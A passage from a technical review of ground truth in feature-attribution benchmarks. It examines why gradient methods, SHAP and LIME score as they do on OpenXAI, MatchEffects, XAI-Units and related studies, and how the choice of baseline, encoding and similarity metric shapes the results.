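| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 0 | 0.029 | 0.682 | 0.046 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common that also have the same sign | ½ | 0.195 | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0 | 0.029 | 0.682 | 0.024 |
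| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | −1 | 0.291 | 0.946 | 0.002 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0 | 0.603 | 0.923 | 0.500 |

The first four metrics depend on $K$. Agarwal and colleagues write that they average over all values of $K$, but random scores would then have a feature agreement of about 0.52. The value in the table is 0.149, which fits an average over the top quarter of the features ($K = 1$ to 6 on HELOC). The other datasets show the same pattern, so these four metrics probably cover only the highest-ranked features.

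The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients score 1.000 on all six metrics on HELOC. The rank correlations show how the methods compare on all eight datasets:

| Dataset | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | LIME | Gradient × input | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.895 | 0.868 | 0.008 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.122 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
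| HELOC | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.002 |
| Adult Income | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.215 | 0.319 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.320 | 0.287 | 0.009 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.920 | −0.006 | −0.053 | −0.006 |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 | −0.076 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.280 | 0.208 | −0.013 |

On three of the eight datasets, SHAP does about as well as random scores. Taken at face value, the table would mean that one of the most widely used attribution methods is worthless for the simplest kind of classifier.

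The public OpenXAI leaderboard shows different numbers. On HELOC, the gradient and integrated gradients again have a rank correlation of 1.000, but their feature agreement is 0.957 and their sign agreement is only 0.469. The feature agreement is probably the maximum possible, because HELOC has 23 features and the area under a perfect curve from $K = 1$ to $K = 23$, divided by 23, is 22/23, or 0.957. The sign agreement probably depends on which class the method explained. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so their gradients have opposite signs. Explaining whichever class the model predicts would therefore reverse all the signs for about half of the applicants, since the two classes in HELOC are roughly equal in size. The scores in the latest version of the paper do not have this problem.

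### Why gradient methods get perfect scores

The perfect scores follow from algebra. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so their partial derivatives are the weights. Those of the probability $p$ are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1 - p)\, w_i$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and is the same for every feature, so the gradient of the probability has the same ranking and the same signs as the weights. The six metrics use only rankings and signs. Any correct calculation of the gradient therefore scores 1.000 for every logistic regression on every dataset. SmoothGrad averages positive multiples of $w$, so the same is true of it. (On Adult Income, the gradient scores 0.998 or 0.999 on four of the metrics. This may be a rounding error, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model is almost certain.)

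Integrated gradients would normally not get a perfect score. The standard method multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline, but Agarwal and colleagues switched this multiplication off. What remains is an average of positive multiples of $w$, which no longer satisfies completeness. With the multiplication and a baseline of zero, the scores for the probability would be

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i x_i \int_0^1 p_\alpha (1 - p_\alpha) \, d\alpha$$

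where $p_\alpha$ is the probability at fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to $x$. The integral is again positive and the same for every feature, so the rankings and signs would be those of $w_i x_i$, exactly as for gradient × input. The rank correlation of integrated gradients on HELOC would drop from 1.000 to 0.291 because of a single setting.

SHAP's results are close to those of gradient × input for a similar reason. The SHAP settings include no background data, so Captum, the software library that Agarwal and colleagues use, replaces absent features with zeros. With this baseline, the exact Shapley values for the log-odds are $w_i x_i$. Since the features run from 0 to 1, $w_i x_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ unless the product is zero. This explains why SHAP's sign agreement on HELOC equals its feature agreement, while random scores get about half of the signs wrong. SHAP's low scores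 therefore come mainly from the multiplication by $x_i$, not from a failure to detect what the model does.

The effect is especially strong for categorical features. The German Credit data have 20 features, but the model takes 60 columns as input because each category gets its own column. Most of these columns are zero for any one applicant. If an applicant does not rent their home, the column for renting contributes nothing to their score relative to a baseline of zero. But if that column has the largest weight in the model, the reference still ranks it first for this applicant. In the synthetic data, all features are continuous and few values are close to zero, which is probably why SHAP's rank correlation is as high as 0.868 there.

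Agarwal and colleagues write that such findings show how OpenXAI can help identify the limitations of existing methods. The results for SHAP and gradient × input do not support this, because an exact decomposition would get equally low scores. The comparison is more informative for LIME, which estimates slopes by random sampling in this benchmark. Its rank correlations of 0.876 to 0.995 measure how well it recovers those slopes.

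OpenXAI also has two metrics that need no reference. One adds a small amount of random noise to a method's top $k$ features and measures how much the predicted probability changes. A larger change counts as better. (The other adds noise to the remaining features, and there a smaller change is better.) These metrics may seem to provide independent evidence, since they rank the methods in much the same way. On HELOC, the change is 0.076 for the gradient and LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. But for a logistic regression and normally distributed noise with a small standard deviation $s$, the expected change is approximately

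$$p(1-p)\, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in T} w_i^2}$$

where $T$ is the set of top features. This is largest when $T$ contains the features with the largest weights, so the gradient has the best possible ranking here as well. The metric asks how much the output responds to small changes, which is the question that gradients answer.

For neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues have no reference, so they rely on these two metrics. The gradient usually does well there too, but on German Credit the change is 0.056 for the gradient, compared with 0.065 for gradient × input and 0.063 for SHAP. One possible reason is that noise in a category column switches the category on or off, which is not a small change.

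### The case for using gradients

The gradient has the practical advantages of being exact and quick to compute. Software can differentiate a model without sampling, and one backward pass through a neural network gives all the partial derivatives. By comparison, computing exact Shapley values for the 23 features of HELOC without shortcuts would require evaluating the value function on more than eight million sets of features.

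More importantly, the gradient requires no baseline or value function, so two researchers who calculate it for the same loan model get the same reference if they use the same units and explain the same output.

Gradients are also useful for predicting the effect of changing a feature. In a linear model, changing the features by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$ changes the output by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If each thousand euros of debt lowers an applicant's score by 0.3 points, paying off two thousand euros raises it by 0.6 points. You can't work this out from a decomposition that assigns −4 points to debt unless you also know how far the applicant's debt is from the baseline. This is essentially the argument of Han and colleagues, who want an explanation of a linear model to recover its weights. Their argument is the best available defence of the reference used in OpenXAI, which one of them, Himabindu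 Lakkaraju, co-wrote. Some theorems also support using gradients for some purposes.

Using the gradient also involves an arbitrary choice, the units of each feature, which has a similar role to the choice of baseline in a decomposition. Ranking features by their weights requires a common scale, and OpenXAI creates one by dividing each feature by its range in the data. A single applicant with an extremely high income makes the range of incomes much wider. A model that makes the same predictions then has a larger weight on rescaled income, and income may move up the ranking for everyone.

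It is also unclear what to do with models that have no useful gradient. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps at a few thresholds, so its gradient is zero at nearly every input. SenecaRC and OpenXAI avoid this problem because they take their references from smooth formulas and logistic regressions.

### Is one vector for every applicant a global explanation?

Rahnama and colleagues object that the weights of a logistic regression are the same for every input. They argue that the weights are therefore a global explanation, which summarises feature importance for a whole dataset, and that comparing local explanations with them can lead to incorrect conclusions. They propose using the model's additive terms $w_j x_j$ instead. Rahnama adds that inputs with substantially different feature values and outputs should have different ground truths.

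This objection is wrong about sensitivity. The weights are the same for every applicant because the log-odds respond in the same way for every applicant. Similarly, a surveyor who reports a 5% slope at each point on a road with a constant 5% slope has not confused local measurements with an average. In a nonlinear model, the gradient would differ from one input to the next.

Even in logistic regression, the gradient of the probability varies between applicants because it equals the coefficients multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 for an applicant with a probability of 50% but about 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%, so the same small change in debt affects the first applicant's probability about 25 times as much. OpenXAI's metrics don't capture this difference because they compare only rankings and signs.

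The objection does hold for methods that claim to decompose the output. If a model applies the same weights to two applicants with different debts, debt contributes different amounts to their scores, so no single vector can be correct for both. Rahnama and colleagues define local explanations as decompositions, since they describe each attribution score as a feature's contribution to the predicted output. Their conclusion is right for the methods they test, which include SHAP. But the weights are unsuitable as ground truth for these methods because they are not contributions, and calling them "global" obscures this.

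A better version of the objection is that tests on a linear model cannot show whether a method responds to the input it is supposed to explain, even if sensitivity is the right quantity to measure. Suppose a method ignores the applicant, fits one linear model to the log-odds over the whole dataset and returns its coefficients every time. For a logistic regression, this method would recover $w$ and get perfect scores on OpenXAI. For a nonlinear model, it would be useless for explaining individual predictions. Tests on SenecaRC can expose this problem, at least when SenecaRC's formula is nonlinear.

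The latest version of the OpenXAI paper keeps the weights as its reference and does not discuss these objections.

### Are coefficients the wrong quantity for SHAP and LIME?

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) criticise two papers from 2020 for using the coefficients of linear regressions to grade methods such as LIME and SHAP, a practice they call "inappropriate for these explainers". The criticism also applies to OpenXAI, although they do not direct it there.

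They point out that SHAP scores are contributions relative to an average, while coefficients are neither contributions nor relative to an average. They convert the scores by adding back each feature's average contribution. In a linear model, SHAP gives $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, and adding $w_i \mu_i$ gives the model's own term $w_i x_i$.

One can also convert in the other direction. Dividing a feature's SHAP score by its distance from the mean gives the coefficient:

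$$w_i = \frac{\phi_i}{x_i - \mu_i}$$

For the model $2a - b$, the Shapley values were $(-1, -3)$, and the features were −0.5 and 3 from their means. Dividing each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its mean gives $(2, -1)$, which is the reference. So even when the scores have a rank correlation of −1 with the coefficients, the coefficients can be recovered from the scores, the input and the mean. The division fails only for a feature exactly at its mean, where the SHAP score is zero whatever the coefficient. The objection is therefore correct for SHAP.

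For LIME, the objection is about units. Carmichael and Scheirer explain that LIME standardises the data before fitting its linear model, so it measures each feature in standard deviations from the mean. If $\theta_i$ is LIME's coefficient for feature $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is that feature's standard deviation, the slope in the original units is $\theta_i / \sigma_i$. Without this correction, LIME can rank the features in the wrong order. For a model with weights 2 and 1 and features with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, LIME's coefficients are 0.2 and 0.3, so the second feature seems more important.

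OpenXAI rescales features to the same range, but their standard deviations can still differ. Agarwal and colleagues do not mention correcting for this, so these differences may explain part of why LIME scores below 1.000, along with the noise from using only a thousand random samples.

This objection is weaker than the one about SHAP. After the correction, LIME's coefficient is the same quantity as the model's weight, so the comparison is fair. Carmichael and Scheirer then multiply the coefficient by the feature's value, but only because their reference consists of contributions. Their conversion assumes that LIME does not discretize continuous features. Their experiments and OpenXAI's meet this assumption, but LIME discretizes such features by default.

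### Which question does a LIME coefficient answer?

Whether coefficients are a fair reference for LIME depends on whether LIME sorts feature values into bins. Without bins, its scores are close to gradients, and it is easy to see why. Suppose LIME adds independent, normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $s$ to the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. With many samples, the coefficient of feature $i$ approaches the left-hand side of this equation:

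$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon_i \, f(x + \varepsilon)\bigr]}{s^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

SmoothGrad calculates the right-hand side, and the equality is known as Stein's lemma. LIME also gives nearby samples more weight, which has roughly the same effect as narrowing the noise. So LIME without bins is a way to estimate SmoothGrad when a model's gradients are not accessible. Agarwal and colleagues use the same noise for both methods, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

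Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model, the score default LIME gives each feature is proportional to that feature's coefficient, which they describe as a desirable property. But default LIME groups feature values into bins, and the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the bin that the input falls into, so the result doesn't justify using coefficients as the reference. When the weights on the samples are nearly equal, the constant is the mean of the input's bin minus the average mean of the other bins.

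For example, suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 3. The four default bins have means of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. For an input in the lowest bin, the other three means average 0.625, so LIME's score is 3 × (0.125 − 0.625), or −1.5. For the other bins, it is −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The model's coefficient is 3 in all four cases, so LIME's score has the opposite sign for half of the inputs.

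The ranking of features can change too. Suppose two features with this distribution have weights of 2 and 1. If the first is in its second-lowest bin and the second is in its highest bin, LIME gives them scores of −0.33 and 0.5. Both coefficients are positive and the first is larger, so LIME's ranking and one of its signs would count as wrong against OpenXAI's reference.

These scores are close to Shapley values. Averaged over all inputs in the same bin, the Shapley value $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ becomes $w_i(m_i - \mu_i)$, where $m_i$ is the bin's mean. If all bins contain equal shares of the data, default LIME gives this average multiplied by $p/(p-1)$, where $p$ is now the number of bins. For four bins, the factor is 4/3. Like SHAP but more coarsely, default LIME measures how much the feature's value raises or lowers the output compared with other values.

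Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that default LIME gives features the model does not use a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. The coefficients of these features are also zero, so they can still be used to test whether LIME identifies unused features. For the order and signs of the other features, the coefficients are as unsuitable a ground truth for default LIME as they are for SHAP. OpenXAI's high scores for LIME apply only to the version without bins, so anyone who runs LIME with its default settings cannot rely on them.

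## What do benchmarks find when the ground truth is the model's own additive terms?

When the ground truth is a model's own additive terms, SHAP usually performs best, and its errors are close to zero if the benchmark corrects for SHAP's baseline. One large study found that both SHAP and LIME fail on many simple classifiers, but much of that failure comes from how the study encoded its data and compared the scores.

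### Model-Intrinsic Additive Scores

Rahnama and colleagues reject raw coefficients as a reference for local explanations. They instead use the terms that a model adds up to produce its output, which they call Model-Intrinsic Additive Scores. In a linear regression, the score of feature $j$ is $w_j x_j$, so the model $2a - b$ from the earlier example has scores of $(1, -3)$ at $a = 0.5$, $b = 3$. Logistic regression uses the same formula, but the scores add up to the log-odds rather than the probability.

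The third model type in the study is Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed within each class. Its log-odds for class $c$ are a constant plus one term per feature:

$$\lambda_j = \log \frac{\mathcal{N}(x_j \mid \mu_{c,j}, \sigma^2_{c,j})}{\mathcal{N}(x_j \mid \mu_{\neg c,j}, \sigma^2_{\neg c,j})}$$

The term is positive if the feature's value is more typical of class $c$ than of the other class.

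Rahnama and colleagues trained linear regressions on 20 regression datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes models on 20 classification datasets. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 5,000 samples per explanation, as well as local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with the values from other data points and averages the change in the output. They measured accuracy by the Spearman rank correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute reference scores. They expect an accurate method to average about 0.7 or more, and no less than 0.5.

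| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

LIME and SHAP score above 0.7 on all 20 datasets with linear regression, but with logistic regression LIME does so on five datasets and SHAP on four. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that people should not trust these methods in their current state for high-stakes classification.

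### Why do the results differ between two linear functions?

This result is strange because the log-odds of a logistic regression are linear too. Rahnama and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the log-odds function, so the methods had to explain a linear function in both cases. They suggest that LIME and SHAP struggle because they fit linear models to probabilities, but this contradicts their use of log-odds. They also suggest that the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries, which is wrong for logistic regression because its boundary is flat.

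The datasets offer a better explanation. Six of the classification datasets have only numerical features, and the other 14 also have categorical ones. The averages for these two groups are very different:

| Model | Datasets | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 numerical | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 14 with categories | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
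| Naive Bayes | 6 numerical | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with categories | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

With only numerical features, LIME does almost as well on logistic regression as on linear regression. The paper reports no categorical features for the regression datasets, so the difference between the two model types may be due to the kind of data used with each.

The baseline matters for categorical features. For a linear function, SHAP gives $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean, while the reference score is $w_j x_j$, and the paper describes no correction for the difference. This doesn't affect the numerical features, which Rahnama and colleagues standardised to a mean of zero. But they one-hot encoded the categorical features, giving each category a column of ones and zeros whose mean is the share $p_j$ of people in that category. For an applicant who does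 not rent, the renting column has a reference score of zero but a Shapley value of $-w_j p_j$, and each score is correct for its own baseline.

This can greatly reduce the rank correlation. If a feature has two categories, both columns are equally far from their means whichever category applies, so SHAP doesn't tend to rank the active column first. If a model had many such features, with equally common categories and weights of equal size and opposite sign for the two columns, even exact Shapley values would have a rank correlation of only about 0.27 with the reference.

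The problem is worse for LIME. When LIME bins the features, it compares a column's value with the only other possible value, so its score is $w_j$ if the category applies and $-w_j$ if it doesn't. Without binning, the score is a slope, which also has the same size whether or not the category applies. If each feature had five categories and the weights were unrelated to which category applied, LIME's expected correlation with the reference would be about 0.06.

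The encoding explains only part of SHAP's failure. With five equally common categories, exact Shapley values could reach a correlation of about 0.70, far above the observed 0.01. SHAP's average on logistic regression also rose from 0.212 to 0.239 after the numerical features were rescaled to between 0 and 1, although rescaling moves their means away from zero and should also have lowered it. LIME's average fell from 0.258 to 0.165.

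The results for permutation importance suggest that something else went wrong. Let $g_j(x_j)$ be a model's term for feature $j$. For all three model types, replacing $x_j$ with the values from all the other data points changes the output by an average of $\mathbb{E}[g_j] - g_j(x_j)$, which is the Shapley value with its sign reversed. Since the study ignores signs, exact Shapley values and permutation importance should have identical accuracy if they use the same background data. But for linear regression on the Quakes dataset, the paper reports 0.845 for SHAP and −0.105 for permutation importance. For naive Bayes on the Haberman dataset, it reports −0.026 and 0.877. At least one of the two methods must have used different data or produced inaccurate scores.

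The effect of sample size supports the same conclusion. On two classification datasets, the accuracy of LIME and SHAP fell sharply when Rahnama and colleagues increased the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000. They suggest that more samples widen the neighbourhood and make the explanation less local. But a wider neighbourhood cannot explain the drop for logistic regression, because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere.

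A further problem with naive Bayes is that its terms do not average zero even when the features do. Suppose a feature has a mean of zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 1 in class $c$ and 2 in the other. Its term is $0.69 - 0.375x^2$, which averages −0.24 if the classes are equally common. SHAP's score is therefore 0.24 higher than the reference for every input.

Using absolute values also hides sign errors. For $2a - b$, the reference is $(1, -3)$ and the Shapley values are $(-1, -3)$. The absolute values are the same, so SHAP would get a perfect correlation despite giving $a$ the opposite sign. A method that reversed every sign would also get a perfect correlation.

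Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that includes a study's value function, baseline and perturbation distribution. Rahnama and colleagues name the software packages they used but not SHAP's background data or LIME's bin settings, so readers cannot tell what caused the low scores.

### How MatchEffects handles interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer correct for SHAP's baseline and extend the comparison to models with interactions. Their models are sums of terms, each of which may depend on several features:

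$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j})$$

$D_j$ is the set of features in term $j$. LIME and SHAP give one score per feature, so they have no single score to compare with a term that depends on two features. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MatchEffects, solves this by comparing sums:

1. List the model's terms and the method's scores, with the features that each one involves.
2. Link a term to a score if they have a feature in common.
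3. Put everything that is linked, directly or through other links, into one group.
4. Compare the total of the method's scores in each group with the total of the model's terms. If both sides of a group contain the same feature sets, compare them one by one.

Suppose a loan model adds two terms, one for income and one for debt multiplied by late payments. MatchEffects compares the attribution score for income with the first term, and the sum of the scores for debt and late payments with the second.

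Before the comparison, Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's slopes by the features' values and add the average contributions back to SHAP's scores, as in the linear case. With interactions, the averages cover all the model's terms in a group:

$$\sum_{k \in \text{group}} \phi_k + \sum_{j \in \text{group}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(x_{D_j})\bigr]$$

For $2a - b$, the average terms are 2 and 0. Adding them to the Shapley values $(-1, -3)$ gives $(1, -3)$, which equals the reference.

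The correction for LIME works only if the terms are linear. For a term $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18, but the term contributes 9. On curved terms, the benchmark therefore grades LIME much like gradient × input.

The correction for SHAP also adds part of the right answer to its scores, since the averages it adds come from the model's true terms. Carmichael and Scheirer measure error mainly by cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of scores point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the true contributions relative to the average are $(2, 1)$ and SHAP returns $(1, 2)$. The cosine distance is 0.2. If both terms average 10, the corrected comparison is between $(12, 11)$ and $(11, 12)$, and the distance falls to 0.004. Subtracting the averages from the reference instead would have avoided this.

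### Results on real and synthetic models

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods on generalized additive models (GAMs), which are sums of smooth curves and a few joint terms, and on neural networks with the same additive structure. Besides LIME and SHAP, they included partial dependence, which averages the output over the data while holding one feature fixed, and MAPLE, which uses a random forest to choose the data points for a local linear model. The fifth method, SHAPR, computes Shapley values that account for correlated features. The table shows the average cosine distances:

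| Dataset | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
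| HELOC | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

COMPAS and HELOC are classification tasks, and the terms of their GAMs add up to the log-odds. SHAP's errors on both are 0.003 or less, which is more evidence that log-odds did not cause its failure in the study by Rahnama and colleagues. On MNIST, SHAP's average error is still low, but its worst explanation exaggerates some contributions and gives others the wrong sign.

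Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, and discarded 16 of them. SHAP had the lowest error overall, and the errors of all methods grew with the number of features and interactions. But each method was scored on a different set of models, because each failed to explain some of them. SHAP explained 91% of the models, partial dependence 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. Some methods ran out of time or memory, and others tried inputs for which the formula had no valid output. LIME even seemed to improve as the number of features grew, because the larger models it could explain were simpler.

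Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the methods eventually fail, especially when features interact. SHAP's failures can only come from estimation error, because exact interventional Shapley values would pass the test on every model. Groups share no features, so the Shapley values in a group always add up to the group's output minus its average, however complicated the interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer used a limited number of samples and reduced the background data to 100 points, and either could have caused the errors. For LIME and MAPLE, the test also counts the difference between a slope and a contribution as an error.

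### What grouping leaves untested

MatchEffects does not check how a method divides an interaction between its features. The model $ab$ has one term, which equals 6 at $(2, 3)$. The Shapley values for a baseline of zero are $(3, 3)$, but MatchEffects rates $(6, 0)$ and $(100, -94)$ just as highly because they also sum to 6. If a model links all its features through interactions, as most neural networks do, they form one group, and the test checks only whether the scores add up to the output.

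Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that a method could exploit this, so they report a second number for how closely the feature sets match. For each linked term and score, they divide the number of features the two share by the number that appear in either, then average the results. For the product $ab$, each score covers one of the term's two features, so the number is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for every method on MNIST, where each term depends on two pixels. This is a useful warning that the comparison is coarse, but the number depends only on which features the scores cover, so the splits $(3, 3)$ and $(100, -94)$ both get 0.5.

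### Choosing a split by switching features off

*XAI-Units* specifies how to divide each interaction between features. It tests methods on small, hand-built neural networks, and its reference is usually the change in the output when a feature returns to its baseline (zero in most tests). For a linear model, this gives $w_i x_i$. Six of the seven methods and variants match it with an average squared error of 0.000, including both estimators of Shapley values. The exception, at 0.005, is a version of LIME that shrinks small coefficients. OpenXAI, where SHAP did no better than random scores on some logistic regressions, uses the same software library, Captum, and differs mainly in its reference.

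When features interact, the attributions depend on which feature returns to its baseline first. In one test, the weight of a continuous feature $x$ depends on a switch $c$. Suppose the weight is 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on. At $x = 2$ with the switch on, the output is 6. *XAI-Units* first sets $x$ to zero, which removes the whole output, and then turns off the switch, which changes nothing, so the reference attributions for $(x, c)$ are $(6, 0)$. Shapley values average over both orders and give $(4, 2)$, so the benchmark would count an exact Shapley explanation as wrong.

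Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a related method for neural networks) all have an error of 0.000 on this test. Sampled Shapley values have an error of 0.073 and KernelSHAP 0.128. But on ordinary networks trained to do the same task, sampled Shapley values have the lowest error, at 0.074, compared with 0.084 for integrated gradients and 0.124 for gradient × input. So the gradient methods' perfect scores are partly due to how the developers built the network.

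In another test, a switch cancels the effect of a continuous feature. If the feature would have added 2, the reference is $(2, -2)$, because the benchmark now credits the feature as if the switch were off and gives the switch the full cancellation. Shapley values are $(1, -1)$, and gradient methods return zero for both features. Exact Shapley values would have a quarter of the squared error of all-zero scores, and the reported errors have a similar ratio, at 0.055 for sampled Shapley values and 0.175 for integrated gradients. The developers do not explain why the switch gets no credit in the first test and the whole cancellation in the second.

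A third test concerns features for which a value of zero carries information, such as heart rate. According to *XAI-Units*, a good method should give such a feature a nonzero score when its value is zero. But the formula in the paper's appendix compares the feature with a baseline of zero, so the reference score for a feature at zero is always zero.

Tests like these are more convincing as checks on software. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a model where it should have had none, and the developers traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applies in the wrong place. With the step in the right place, the error fell to 0.000.

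### Additive terms are not unique

A model can usually be written as a sum of terms in more than one way. For example, adding 5 to one term and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction the same, but it can change which feature ranks first.

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, by Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, tests versions of LIME on a search-ranking model that gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. These outputs are the reference for the explanations. No version of LIME is best in every setting. However, the paper doesn't describe any step that fixes the constant in each output, so part of the reference ranking may be arbitrary.

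Interactions allow more than a shift by a constant. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that part of an interaction can also move into the single-feature terms. For any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$X_1X_2 = \beta X_1 + \alpha X_2 - \alpha\beta + (X_1 - \alpha)(X_2 - \beta)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = -1$, the model $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ becomes $(X_1 + 1)(X_2 + 1) - 1$, which has no separate terms for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each feature seems to matter on its own in the original form, but only in combination with the other in the new one.

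A convention called functional ANOVA settles the matter by requiring each term to average zero over each of its features. This leaves as little as possible in the interactions. Lengerich and colleagues compute it by moving averages out of the joint terms. Take a model that outputs 1 if two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. The procedure starts with a single joint term:

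| | $X_2 = 0$ | $X_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 |

The rows average 0 and 0.5. The procedure subtracts these averages from the table and adds them to the term for $X_1$. It then does the same with the columns and the term for $X_2$. Last, it moves the averages of the single-feature terms into the constant. At $(1, 1)$, the constant, each single-feature term and the interaction term all equal 0.25. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies this procedure to ensembles of decision trees before plotting their terms.

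The convention makes the terms unique only for a given data distribution. If the two features are independent and each is 1 for 90% of people, the terms at $(1, 1)$ are 0.81 for the constant, 0.09 for each feature and 0.01 for the interaction. The model is the same, but each feature's term is now about a third of its previous size. Lengerich and colleagues therefore argue that one has to specify the distribution before interpreting the terms. Ground truth based on these terms depends on background data, as SHAP does.

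### The similarity metric can change the winner

Even with a fixed reference, the best method depends on how a benchmark measures similarity. Suppose the reference is $(3, 2, 1)$, method A returns $(30, 20, 10)$ and method B returns $(2.4, 2.5, 1)$:

| Metric | Method A | Method B | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Cosine distance (lower is better) | 0 | 0.02 | A |
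| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 33.7 | 0.8 | B |

A ranks the features correctly, but its scores add up to 60, while the reference scores add up to 6. B swaps the first two features but gets every amount nearly right. A is therefore better for finding which feature contributed most, and B is better for estimating how much each one contributed.

Such reversals also happen in practice. For logistic regression, Rahnama and colleagues report that LIME does best on rank correlation, permutation importance on cosine similarity and SHAP on Euclidean similarity. They prefer rank correlation because it allows comparisons between methods whose scores have different scales. On Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic models, the ranking of LIME and MAPLE reverses when the metric changes from cosine to Euclidean distance.

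Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, finds the same with a reference that corrects for the baseline. In one test, a linear formula generates the labels, and the reference is $|w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)|$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean. Katakam's own method, a filtered version of gradient × input, has the highest rank correlation, at 0.707 compared with 0.696 for LIME and 0.642 for SHAP. But LIME is best at picking out the features with the largest reference scores, with a precision of 0.915 compared with 0.895 for Katakam's method and 0.801 for SHAP. SHAP does slightly better than LIME only on the third metric, the share of the total score that goes to irrelevant features (16.0% compared with 17.2%).

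The scores in an output decomposition should add up to the right total, but rank correlation and cosine distance don't measure this, because neither changes if a method multiplies all its scores by ten.

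## Can Shapley values serve as the ground truth, and which version?

Shapley values are a sound ground truth for methods that try to estimate them, as long as the reference and the method use the same value function. Otherwise, even a perfect estimator gets a poor score. This is easy to overlook because the usual argument for Shapley values makes them sound like the only correct answer.

### Why only one set of scores satisfies the axioms

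The argument relies on four axioms for the scores computed from a value function $v$: completeness, symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores), dummy (a feature that never changes $v$ gets a score of zero) and linearity (if a value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores).

Shapley's proof that only one rule satisfies all four starts with simple value functions. Let $u_T(S)$ be 1 if the known features $S$ include every feature in the set $T$, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ never change the output, so they get zero. The features in $T$ are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function is a constant plus a unique weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines its scores.

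Sundararajan and Najmi show by counterexample that symmetry does not follow from Lundberg and Lee's other conditions, as Lundberg and Lee had argued it did. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with background data in which each feature is almost always 0, the Shapley values are about ⅓ each. A rule that adds the features in one fixed order and gives each the change it causes also satisfies all of those conditions, but it gives almost everything to the last feature.

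Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all four axioms for a stated value function. If a method is claimed to satisfy those axioms, a benchmark can count any difference from the Shapley values as an error. This test also works for decision trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

### The choice of value function

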